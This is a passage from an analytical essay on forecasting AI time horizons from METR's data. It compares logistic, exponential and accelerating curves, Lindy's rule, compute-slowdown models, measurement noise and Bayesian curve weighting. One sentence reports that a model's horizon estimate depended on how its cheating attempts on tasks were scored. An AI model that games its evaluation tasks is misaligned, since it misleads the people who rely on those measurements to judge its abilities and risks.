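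The inflection date implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve doubles only once more after its inflection point. METR's estimate for GPT-5, which came out two months after that date, was 137 minutes. A curve that passes close to this estimate was at about two hours at its inflection point in early June, so it would level off at about four hours. Sandberg and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which the inflection point is close to the latest data and the ceiling is not far above the current level.

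The data did not include Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was already above that ceiling. That measurement could not settle whether the ceiling was wrong, because METR's interval for the model ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

### Multiplying S-curves

Besides the single logistic curve, Ge and colleagues fit a second model that splits ability into a base part, which comes from training on large amounts of data, and a reasoning part, which comes from the newer training behind reasoning models. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the model multiplies them. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability around 12 September 2024, when o1-preview, the first reasoning model, was released, and the inflection point of reasoning ability in the near future. In this model, reasoning produced most of the gains of the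 past two years, and progress will flatten when reasoning ability does, unless a new source of improvement appears.

They support the model with a theorem about the product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and σ is the logistic function from METR's success curve, with a ceiling of 1. When j of the k curves have passed their inflection points, the product is roughly e^(−α·(k − j)²/2). The exponent depends on the square of the number of curves that have not reached their inflection points, so the product is tiny at first and rises extremely fast. After the last inflection point, it lies between a quarter and 1.

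The next table works this out for four curves spaced two units apart.

| Time | Product | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000018 | |
| 2 | 0.0000027 | 1,500-fold |
| 4 | 0.00094 | 360-fold |
| 6 | 0.052 | 55-fold |
| 8 | 0.43 | 8.4-fold |
| 10 | 0.86 | 2.0-fold |
| 12 | 0.98 | 1.1-fold |

On a linear scale, an observer at time 8 sees a quantity that was too small to notice for a long time and is now growing rapidly, but it has only a little more than one doubling left. The theorem therefore counters the objection to plateau forecasts that nothing growing so fast could be about to stop.

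The last column also shows a weakness in the argument. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and a logistic curve's growth rate always falls. The growth rate of a product of logistic curves that all run from the start therefore always falls too, but the growth rate of METR's horizons rose in 2024. To reproduce that rise, the model needs a factor that starts to contribute only partway through, as reasoning plausibly did. But if one such factor arrived in 2024, another could arrive later, and the earlier data would not predict it.

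Ge and colleagues accept this. They write that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that answering this requires knowledge of the field. They also call the multiplication critical to their analysis and say it needs much more validation. The model has only two parts, although larger training runs and better data drove much of the progress before GPT-4. Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they end the conference version by calling for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

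### What METR measured next

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper and had a horizon of about 12 hours, about three times the four-hour ceiling. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours, about four times the ceiling.

Part of the gap comes from the change in METR's tasks. The four-hour ceiling is based on the old task suite, and GPT-5's horizon was 55 per cent longer on the new one. Dividing the new results by 1.55 gives 7.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.2 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The lower end of the interval then falls to about 3.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is below the ceiling, but only to 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The plateau of June 2025 is therefore very unlikely with or without this adjustment.

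The two-part model did little better. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. METR's long-run line gives a little over four hours for that date, so both curves were already too low in February. Ge and colleagues, who criticised the exponential, had expected it to be too high.

None of this rules out a logistic curve with a higher ceiling. If month 0 in the first table is February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, the curve with a ceiling of 100 hours gives 4.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.3 for Claude Mythos Preview. The curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours gives 4.4, 7.2 and 10.0. All six values lie inside METR's intervals. The horizons on the two curves would not differ by a factor of two until about August 2027.

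A plateau can also be false. Once a system passes nearly every task in a test suite, its measured horizon depends on a handful of failures and can stop rising while its ability continues to improve. METR noted in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its enlarged suite had few tasks that the newest models could not do. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

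According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially in that update. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

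Progress on some kinds of task could hide a plateau on others. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which a tenth of the population catches the disease easily and the rest may or may not. They tried two quite different assumptions about the larger group. The case counts were the same for 18 days, because all the early cases came from the smaller group, and then diverged sharply. In AI, tasks with checkable answers may be like the smaller group. Reinforcement learning works well on them, and most of METR's measurements come from them, so a smooth trend in those measurements is weak evidence about work that can't be checked automatically.

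In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work already shows slower growth. He used data from inside two AI companies to estimate the 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, it was about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a plateau, and growth can slow without reaching a ceiling, but these figures come from the work that the forecasts are ultimately about.

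### The rule that a trend lasts about as long again

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) centres on the failed forecast. He agrees that every exponential ends eventually, but objects that forecasters keep placing the end at the time of their analysis. He gives two other examples. Successive editions of the World Energy Outlook, an annual energy report, forecast that growth in new solar power would level off, but each time it continued at the same rate. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to flatten in countries where they then kept falling.

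He thinks a forecaster who understands what drives a trend should model it directly. For a forecaster who does not, he recommends Lindy's Law, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years ago, so the default forecast is another seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is then 22 per cent.

The figure follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let A be the trend's age now and S the total time it will last. The fraction already over, A/S, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if S is at least A + s, which means that the fraction is at most A/(A + s). The probability of that is

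P(at least s more years) = A/(A + s)

With A = 7 and s = 2, the probability that the trend continues is 7/9, or 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two years. The probability falls to one half when s equals A, so the median remaining life is seven years. The average is infinite because very long lives get so much weight. The formula gives a 10 per cent chance that the trend ends within about nine months and a 10 per cent chance that it lasts at least another 63 years.

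Alexander illustrates the idea with geysers. If a visitor knows only that a geyser erupted ten minutes ago, the same formula gives a 60/70, or 86 per cent, chance of an eruption in the next hour. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in a billion.

The result depends on when the trend began. Alexander calls a 2019 start somewhat arbitrary and suggests 2017 as an alternative. He also states the rule in terms of the time since the trend last changed shape. In METR's data, the last change was the speed-up in 2024.

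| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Median time left | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |

A reader who accepts the bend in METR's data should therefore use a figure closer to 50 per cent than 22. However, the rule does not predict the direction of the next change, so growth could accelerate further instead of reaching a plateau.

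The rule also assumes that time is the right thing to measure. If a forecaster applied the same reasoning to the horizon itself, the median ceiling would be twice the current horizon, and a trend that doubles every four months would reach that ceiling in four months. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the reasoning works poorly for the level of an S-curve, because an S-curve is near its bottom or top most of the time. They accept using the rule to estimate the inflection date if the starting date is known, but with caution, since the physicist Carlton Caves has criticised the rule in general.

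The rule's main weakness is that it ignores what people know about AI, such as how much chips cost, how long data centres take to build and how fast spending has grown. Alexander says the rule is for people who reject all such models. He uses it mainly to argue that anyone who forecasts an early plateau should either describe the process that causes it or explain why the default does not apply. The rule is less useful for predicting the date of a plateau.

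### Trends that did flatten

Alexander's example of a real plateau is the airspeed record. Designers raised it through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its physical limit and a better one replaced it. The last generation set the current record of about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976, and no government or company wanted to pay for a successor.

The duration rule would have missed the plateau in the airspeed record after 1976. Powered flight was then 73 years old, so under the rule the record had a 97 per cent chance of rising for at least two more years. One miss does not refute the rule, which implied a 3 per cent chance of this outcome and will always be wrong just before a trend ends. But an engineer who knew the limits of the engines and an economist who knew the budgets could have forecast the plateau, which supports Alexander's preference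 for models of the process behind a trend.

World population growth also peaked, eight years after von Foerster extrapolated it. According to Alexander, some falling birth rates have finally levelled off too, possibly including South Korea's in the past year.

A correct plateau forecast can still go wrong later, as happened with US oil production. Hubbert forecast in 1956 that production would peak around 1970, and it did. But it passed that peak in 2018, after drillers had learned to extract oil from shale, because his method had identified the limit of one technology. The airspeed record kept rising past the limits of several technologies before it stopped, and reasoning models may have taken AI past a similar limit in 2024.

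### Slower growth in computing power

Time horizons could also grow more slowly because their inputs do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive how much difference this would make. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

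dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

As in the models that Ord describes, λ is the return to extra research input, here experiments, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Suppose also that training and experiments each take a constant share of all research compute. Then

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

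where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1 per cent rise in training compute. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon and doubles its doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. The horizon should therefore grow almost as fast as compute, as OpenAI's did.

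Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to test whether γ is constant. Each is a family of models that come in several sizes but use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and 95 per cent after adjusting for how efficiently developers had used the compute. Gains levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks.

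The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because more of their doublings fall in the slow period.

In this model, slower compute growth gives a slower exponential rather than a ceiling. If compute stopped growing altogether, researchers would keep improving algorithms with the compute they had. The equation for A then gives growth as a power of time, so the horizon would keep rising at an ever lower percentage rate. A logistic curve would therefore be the wrong shape for a plateau that comes from inputs. A version in which γ falls as compute grows fits the two families slightly better and comes closer to flattening.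 It delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

Recent progress has overtaken the 2033 date. If the horizon doubles every 131 days from Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April 2026, it reaches one month in June 2027, before compute growth is due to slow. Halving the growth rate at the start of 2028 would delay only longer horizons. A ten-year horizon would arrive in late 2031 instead of late 2029.

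The main dispute is over the equation for algorithms, which includes compute but not researchers. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more chips. When they add human researchers and halve only compute growth, the growth rate of the horizon falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so including human labour changes the result little. Including AI labour could change it much more, since the supply of AI labour can grow far faster than a company's staff.

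In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research. If so, compute growth alone no longer determines the trend, and a slowdown in compute would slow progress less than the model implies.

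Other economists disagree. Naam cites an analysis by Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check METR's argument because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

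METR also looked for limits in algorithms, compute and data, and saw no major obstacle to continued progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

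## Why a few data points cannot tell the curves apart

An accelerating curve is as hard to identify early as the ceiling of a logistic curve. Suppose a horizon starts at one hour and doubles five times in 20 months, reaching 32 hours. That is close to the pace of the real series since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

If growth is exponential, five doublings in 20 months take 4 months each. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, as in the AI 2027 timelines model, the first takes 4.9 months.

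| Month | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 32 | 32 |
| 24 | 64 | 85 |
| 28 | 128 | 271 |
| 32 | 256 | 1,100 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 76,500 |
| 49 | 4,900 | Infinite |

The two curves have the same value at the start and end of the first 20 months. In month 10, close to where the gap is widest, the exponential is at 5.7 hours and the other curve is at 4.5. METR's January 2026 interval for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes, a factor of four, so a single measurement cannot reveal a 25 per cent gap. The next five doublings take 20 months on the exponential and 12 on the other curve, which becomes infinite 29 months after the last reading.

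In practice the problem is worse, because a forecaster who believes in an exponential will choose the one that best fits the readings. The best-fitting straight line through the logarithms of the accelerating series gives an exponential within 14 per cent of all six readings. If each reading has a 95 per cent interval spanning a factor of four, its typical error is about half a doubling. With six independent readings that noisy, the curvature would be only 0.6 standard errors, and analysts usually want at least two to take an effect seriously.

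### Four trajectories for the same data

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, ran into the same problem with METR's own results. He analysed every system measured on the newer task suite up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, with an item response model. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it derives the chance of success from the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty, D. Moss adds a second equation that ties difficulty to human time t:

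D = u + v·log t + e

Here u and v are constants, and e is a random amount that makes some tasks harder than others of the same length. METR's standard model has no such term. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI systems as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

The third part of the model treats each system's ability as a smooth trend over release date plus a random deviation, because systems released on the same day can differ in ability. Moss tried four shapes for the trend and kept the rest of the model the same. As with the Epoch index, a linear rise in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially.

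| Trend in ability | Parameters | 50% horizon of one month (95% interval) | 50% horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law (either way) | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
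| Saturating (S-curve) | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The one-month dates are useful mainly for comparison with each other. The linear one is a year later than the date from METR's trend since 2023, although the doubling times are nearly the same (4.3 months for Moss, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1).

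To score the fits, Moss estimated how well each would predict results left out of the fitting. The score is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the omitted results, so higher is better. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, is 0.067 for all four.

Taken at face value, a six-point gap means the results are about 400 times more probable under one curve than under another. But the total covers more than 3,000 combinations of system and task, and repeated attempts at the same task are strongly correlated, so a handful of odd results could produce a gap that size. Moss treats the fits as equally good.

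The score is also a weak test of the trend. The model lets every system deviate from the curve, so it can estimate a system's ability from its results on some tasks and predict its results on others with little help from the trend. If Moss left out single results, as is usual, even a rather poor trend would have scored well. A harder test would leave out whole systems, starting with the newest, and predict their results from those of older systems.

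Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. A Bayesian fit begins with a prior, here the range of dates that the analyst considers plausible, and the data then shift or narrow it. The range for the singularity date barely changed after fitting, so any date that such a fit produces is the analyst's assumption.

The power law can bend either way, and the fitted curve accelerated, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. A saturating curve still fit, because the data barely constrain its ceiling.

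He says his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human time for each task as exact. He also did not test how much other priors would change the results, even though his main lesson is that the prior decides the forecast.

### Adding the older systems

Kwa objected that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of Moss's curves would probably fit the older systems badly. He guessed that the straight line in ability and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best.

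Moss then merged the old and new task suites and refitted the four curves. The gap between the best and worst scores shrank to about 3 points, so the longer series separated the curves even less than the short one. None of them follows the data well around 2024, where the merged series has a kink. The older systems are evidence for a fifth shape, two straight lines that meet, which Moss had left out because the fits took so long.

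Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted that shape in a reply to Moss, adding an allowance for errors in the human times. His fit placed the break in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. He then looked for the mixture of the bent line and the single straight line that would best predict results left out of the fit, and found that it put 64 per cent of the weight on the bent line. He called that "a lean, not a clear win", because the two lines fitted almost equally well.

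After a bend in early 2024, growth may continue along a new exponential, or the bend may be the early part of a curve that keeps steepening. Moss thinks the older systems are of little use for forecasting and prefers to leave them out. That is reasonable if growth changed in 2024, but it leaves only about two years of data, and the first example shows how hard it is to tell the curves apart over two years.

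### Why more systems add little

In the example above, 60 independent readings instead of 6 would raise the evidence for curvature from 0.6 standard errors to 2. Measuring 60 real systems would add less evidence, because they are far from independent.

All the systems are tested on the same tasks, so testing more of them doesn't remove errors that come from the tasks. If METR happens to have chosen easy two-hour tasks, the estimated horizon will be too long for every system near that level, including any tested later. An error that raises the whole series evenly doesn't change the shape of the growth curve, but an error at one task length bends it, because systems reach that length at a particular date.

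There are few tasks at each length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original suite that take people between one and four hours, the range that the strongest systems crossed in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 per cent of its attempts at the one- to two-hour tasks and none at the two- to four-hour tasks. The longer group had six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have avoided training on for safety reasons, according to the essay. Failing every attempt at these six tasks pulled the model's measured horizon down to 59 minutes.

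Lewis estimates that a doubling corresponds to about 6 per cent more tasks completed, which is about 14 tasks on a suite of 228. The widest gap between the two curves in the first example is a third of a doubling, or roughly five tasks.

The essay also argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic success curve. A METR researcher replied that other success curves give the same exponential. He thinks the trend arises because the tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of length and raw scores rise at a steady rate. Another reader estimated the horizons without assuming a success curve and got a similar trend with wider intervals. These replies are good evidence that horizons grow roughly exponentially, but they don't show whether the growth rate is slowly changing.

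Systems also resemble one another because their developers adopt the same methods at about the same time. Reasoning training spread through the industry within months of o1, and companies concentrate on coding and machine learning, which make up most of METR's tasks. If ten systems improve because of the same change in method, they are closer to one data point than to ten.

Some of the most useful systems are missing. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in a copy from September, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 are among those without a horizon. One evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR publishes only figures it is confident in, so systems that are hard to measure are more likely to be absent.

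### What unreleased systems add

A few extra systems can matter if they extend the series. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study of the company's internal data mentioned earlier, included models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

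Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could defend a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He thinks the single-jump reading fails once the internal models are included. The recent additions also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

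The interval excludes a speed-up of 1, so a constant pace at Anthropic looks unlikely. But a one-time doubling of speed and a continuing acceleration would both produce a figure near 1.9, and a year of data does not distinguish them. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations.

### The newest systems are the hardest to measure

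The last few readings are the least precise, but they matter most for judging curvature because accelerating and constant growth diverge at the end of a series.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon spans a factor of 11. The researcher who wrote METR's January note on the measure said he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a difference of almost a full doubling. Even the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of nearly five.

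For Claude Mythos Preview, the interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is about 11 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. The Decoder reports that the interval is so wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Those few tasks barely constrain the fitted success curve beyond that point.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating attempts. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because several of the longest tasks then had no data.

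METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the system was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible way to assess one system's risks, but a result interpreted using the trend cannot then serve as a test of the trend.

### What the analyst's choices do to the curve

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry, a statistician, on how much its time horizon estimates depend on modelling assumptions. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. The table shows how several of his changes to the assumptions affect that horizon, and how many doublings each one removes.

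| Analysis | 50% horizon | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard model | 12.0 hours | |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | −0.4 |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours | −1.2 |

Surprisingly, a better record produces a shorter horizon in the second row. METR's logistic curve implies that a strong system almost never fails a very short task, but real systems occasionally do. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length than it would without them. Other systems' horizons changed little because those systems are further from the end of the suite and have enough long tasks to constrain the curve.

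The correction for task lengths deals with a different problem, which is that the lengths are noisy. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In any list of noisy values, the largest are more likely to be too high than too low, so many of METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. A system that completes them is then credited with longer tasks than it has done.

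To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This method is crude. Adding about as much error as the data already contain left Claude Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged in some runs and raised it by 150 per cent in others. He could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, cut the horizons of recent systems by only 10 to 15 per cent.

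Errors in task lengths are more worrying for the growth curve than for any one horizon. Barry estimates that they made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5 and inflated them afterwards. An error that lifts only the end of a series makes an exponential look like an accelerating curve. In the first example, every reading on the accelerating curve was within a fifth of a doubling of the best exponential. The correction to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon alone is more than three times that.

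METR's own mistake worked in the same direction. The stray term it removed in March had lengthened the horizons of recent systems by up to 25%, with less effect on earlier ones. An increase of 25% is a third of a doubling, which is also the widest gap between the two curves in the example.

Other corrections push horizons up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to include uncertainty in the human times. Allowing for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its task lengths, raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

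That result explains why people can trust the doubling time and still disagree about the curve. A correction that multiplies every horizon by a similar factor shifts the line without changing its slope. Curvature is much easier to distort, because a correction that affects recent systems only slightly more than old ones can create or hide it. ErnestScribbler describes one possible bias of this sort, which cannot be tested with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the error would grow as systems became able to do them.

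The 80% horizon is even less certain. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes. Moss's model gives about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because tasks that are unusually hard for their length lower the average success rate. Barry agreed that the estimate should be for a randomly picked task, but his Bayesian model gave recent 80% horizons roughly twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model gave such a low result because it mixed timed tasks with tasks whose lengths were only estimates.

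Using the random task instead of the average one delays Moss's linear forecast of a one-month horizon at 80 per cent reliability from February 2029 to October 2030. The curve keeps its shape, so this adds uncertainty about the date but gives no evidence about the form of growth.

### What would separate the curves

The five-doubling example shows which improvements would help most. The table gives the strength of the evidence for curvature if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, assuming evenly spaced readings with independent errors.

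| Growth observed | Readings | Width of each 95% interval | Evidence for curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five doublings | 6 | Factor of 4 | 0.6 standard errors |
| Five doublings | 6 | Factor of 2 | 1.3 |
| Five doublings | 60 | Factor of 4 | 2.0 |
| Ten doublings | 11 | Factor of 4 | 2.9 |

Observing twice as many doublings helps more than testing ten times as many systems. Over ten doublings, the accelerating curve differs from any straight line by up to nine-tenths of a doubling, which is too much for a small change in slope to account for. Narrower intervals would also help, but for the difference to reach two standard errors with six readings, METR would have to cut each interval from a factor of four to a factor of about 1.5.

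Strongly curved growth is easier to detect or rule out. If each doubling took 20 per cent less time than the last, the same five doublings would leave only ten months before the singularity, so the next year's measurements would show whether growth was following that curve. A mild acceleration and a plain exponential both remain possible for much longer.

Waiting for more doublings helps only if they can be measured. In the example, the exponential reaches about 120 hours by about month 28, while the other curve reaches about 240. The longest tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take about 30 hours, so the curves would separate beyond the range the suite could measure.

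Timing people on tasks that long takes many hours. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which comes to 668 hours for a one-month task of 167 hours. Four such tasks would take more time than all the human attempts in the original study, which totalled 2,529 hours. Many people would also fail or give up, as they did on most of the tasks over eight hours. Estimating the lengths instead avoids this work but brings back the errors that Barry found.

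The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 can help, provided that the old and new tasks are on the same scale. Adding tasks in January had already shortened the measured doubling time. If difficulty rose only slowly with human time beyond the present range, which Fithian and Nguyen consider possible, horizons would rise sharply once systems entered that range, and a singularity would seem close. Testing older systems on the new tasks would detect some of this effect, but those systems fail nearly all the longest tasks, so their results would contain little information about that range.

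## Forecasting when the data cannot choose the curve

Forecasters who need a date now cannot wait for data on longer tasks to distinguish the curves. They usually average several curves, treat the curvature as an unknown quantity, derive the curve from the causes of progress, or forecast only a short way ahead. Each approach still requires judgement beyond what the data show.

### Weighting several curves

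The AI 2027 timelines model gave probabilities to three growth patterns instead of choosing one. A forecaster who does this can update the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

w_i = π_i·m_i / (π_1·m_1 + π_2·m_2 + …)

Here π_i is the prior weight of curve i, w_i is its final weight, and m_i is the probability of the observed data under that curve, averaged over the parameter values that the forecaster considers plausible. If every curve explains the data equally well, the m_i terms cancel and the final weights equal the prior weights.

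The data barely distinguish the two curves that rise from 1 hour to 32 hours in 20 months. With six readings, each with an interval spanning a factor of four, the estimated curvature was 0.6 standard errors from zero. The data are therefore about e^(0.6²/2), or 1.2, times as probable under the accelerating curve as under the exponential. At two standard errors, they would be 7.4 times as probable.

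| Prior weight on acceleration | Final weight, data 1.2 times as probable | Final weight, data 7.4 times as probable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 65% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |

Two people who start at 20 and 80 per cent are still 60 points apart after seeing the weaker data.

Averaging the curves changes the forecast. Suppose we want to forecast when the horizon will reach 4,096 hours, which is about two working years and seven doublings beyond the last reading. The accelerating curve reaches it in 15 months and the exponential in 28. Suppose also that each date has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 months, and that the curves have equal weight.

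| Forecast | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating curve | 15 months | 11 to 19 |
| Exponential | 28 months | 24 to 32 |
| 50-50 mixture | 21.5 months | 12.5 to 30.5 |

The mixture's interval is 18 months wide, while each curve's interval is under 8. Neither curve makes the mixture's median date likely, since the chance of arrival between months 19 and 24 is only 9 per cent, so quoting the median alone would mislead. The median also depends on the weights. It is 16 months with 80 per cent on the accelerating curve and 27 months with 20 per cent.

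A mixture gives no probability to a curve that the forecaster left out, and including several similar curves gives extra weight to the behaviour they share. Someone who weights an exponential, a quadratic, a double exponential and a hyperbola equally puts 75 per cent on acceleration, perhaps without meaning to.

The AI Futures Project now weights forecasting methods rather than growth curves. Each of its forecasters chooses how much weight to give time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The revenue method uses the observation that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results.

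The agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because all three feed the same model, with the same projections of computing power and staff. The forecasters also acknowledge that their existing views may have biased their parameter choices, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he chose his parameters.

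Some forecasters then widen the result by hand. Halstead got a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035 from the model, and lowered these to 60 and 80. Lifland also allows for unknown errors, partly because doing so worked before. The older model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer. Such adjustments allow for curves and mistakes that nobody has listed, but the data do not determine how large an adjustment to make.

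### A shape parameter with a prior

The growth law dx/dt = a·x^(1+b) covers a continuous range of curves as b varies. A forecaster can put a prior distribution over b instead of assigning weights to an exponential and a single hyperbola. The AI Futures Model's parameter d works this way.

The prior then largely determines the date. Suppose the horizon is now growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, or 0.154 a month. The singularity is then 1/(0.154·b) months away. The table compares three priors, each uniform over its range.

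| Range for b | Median wait | Chance of more than 10 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 43 months | 18% | Infinite |
| 0 to 0.15 | 87 months | 36% | Infinite |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 65 months | 4% | 71 months |

If b is 0.15, each doubling takes about 10 per cent less time than the last. Few people could justify an upper limit of 0.3 for b over one of 0.15, yet that choice doubles the median. Fitting to the data does little to correct it, as Moss found when his range of singularity dates barely changed.

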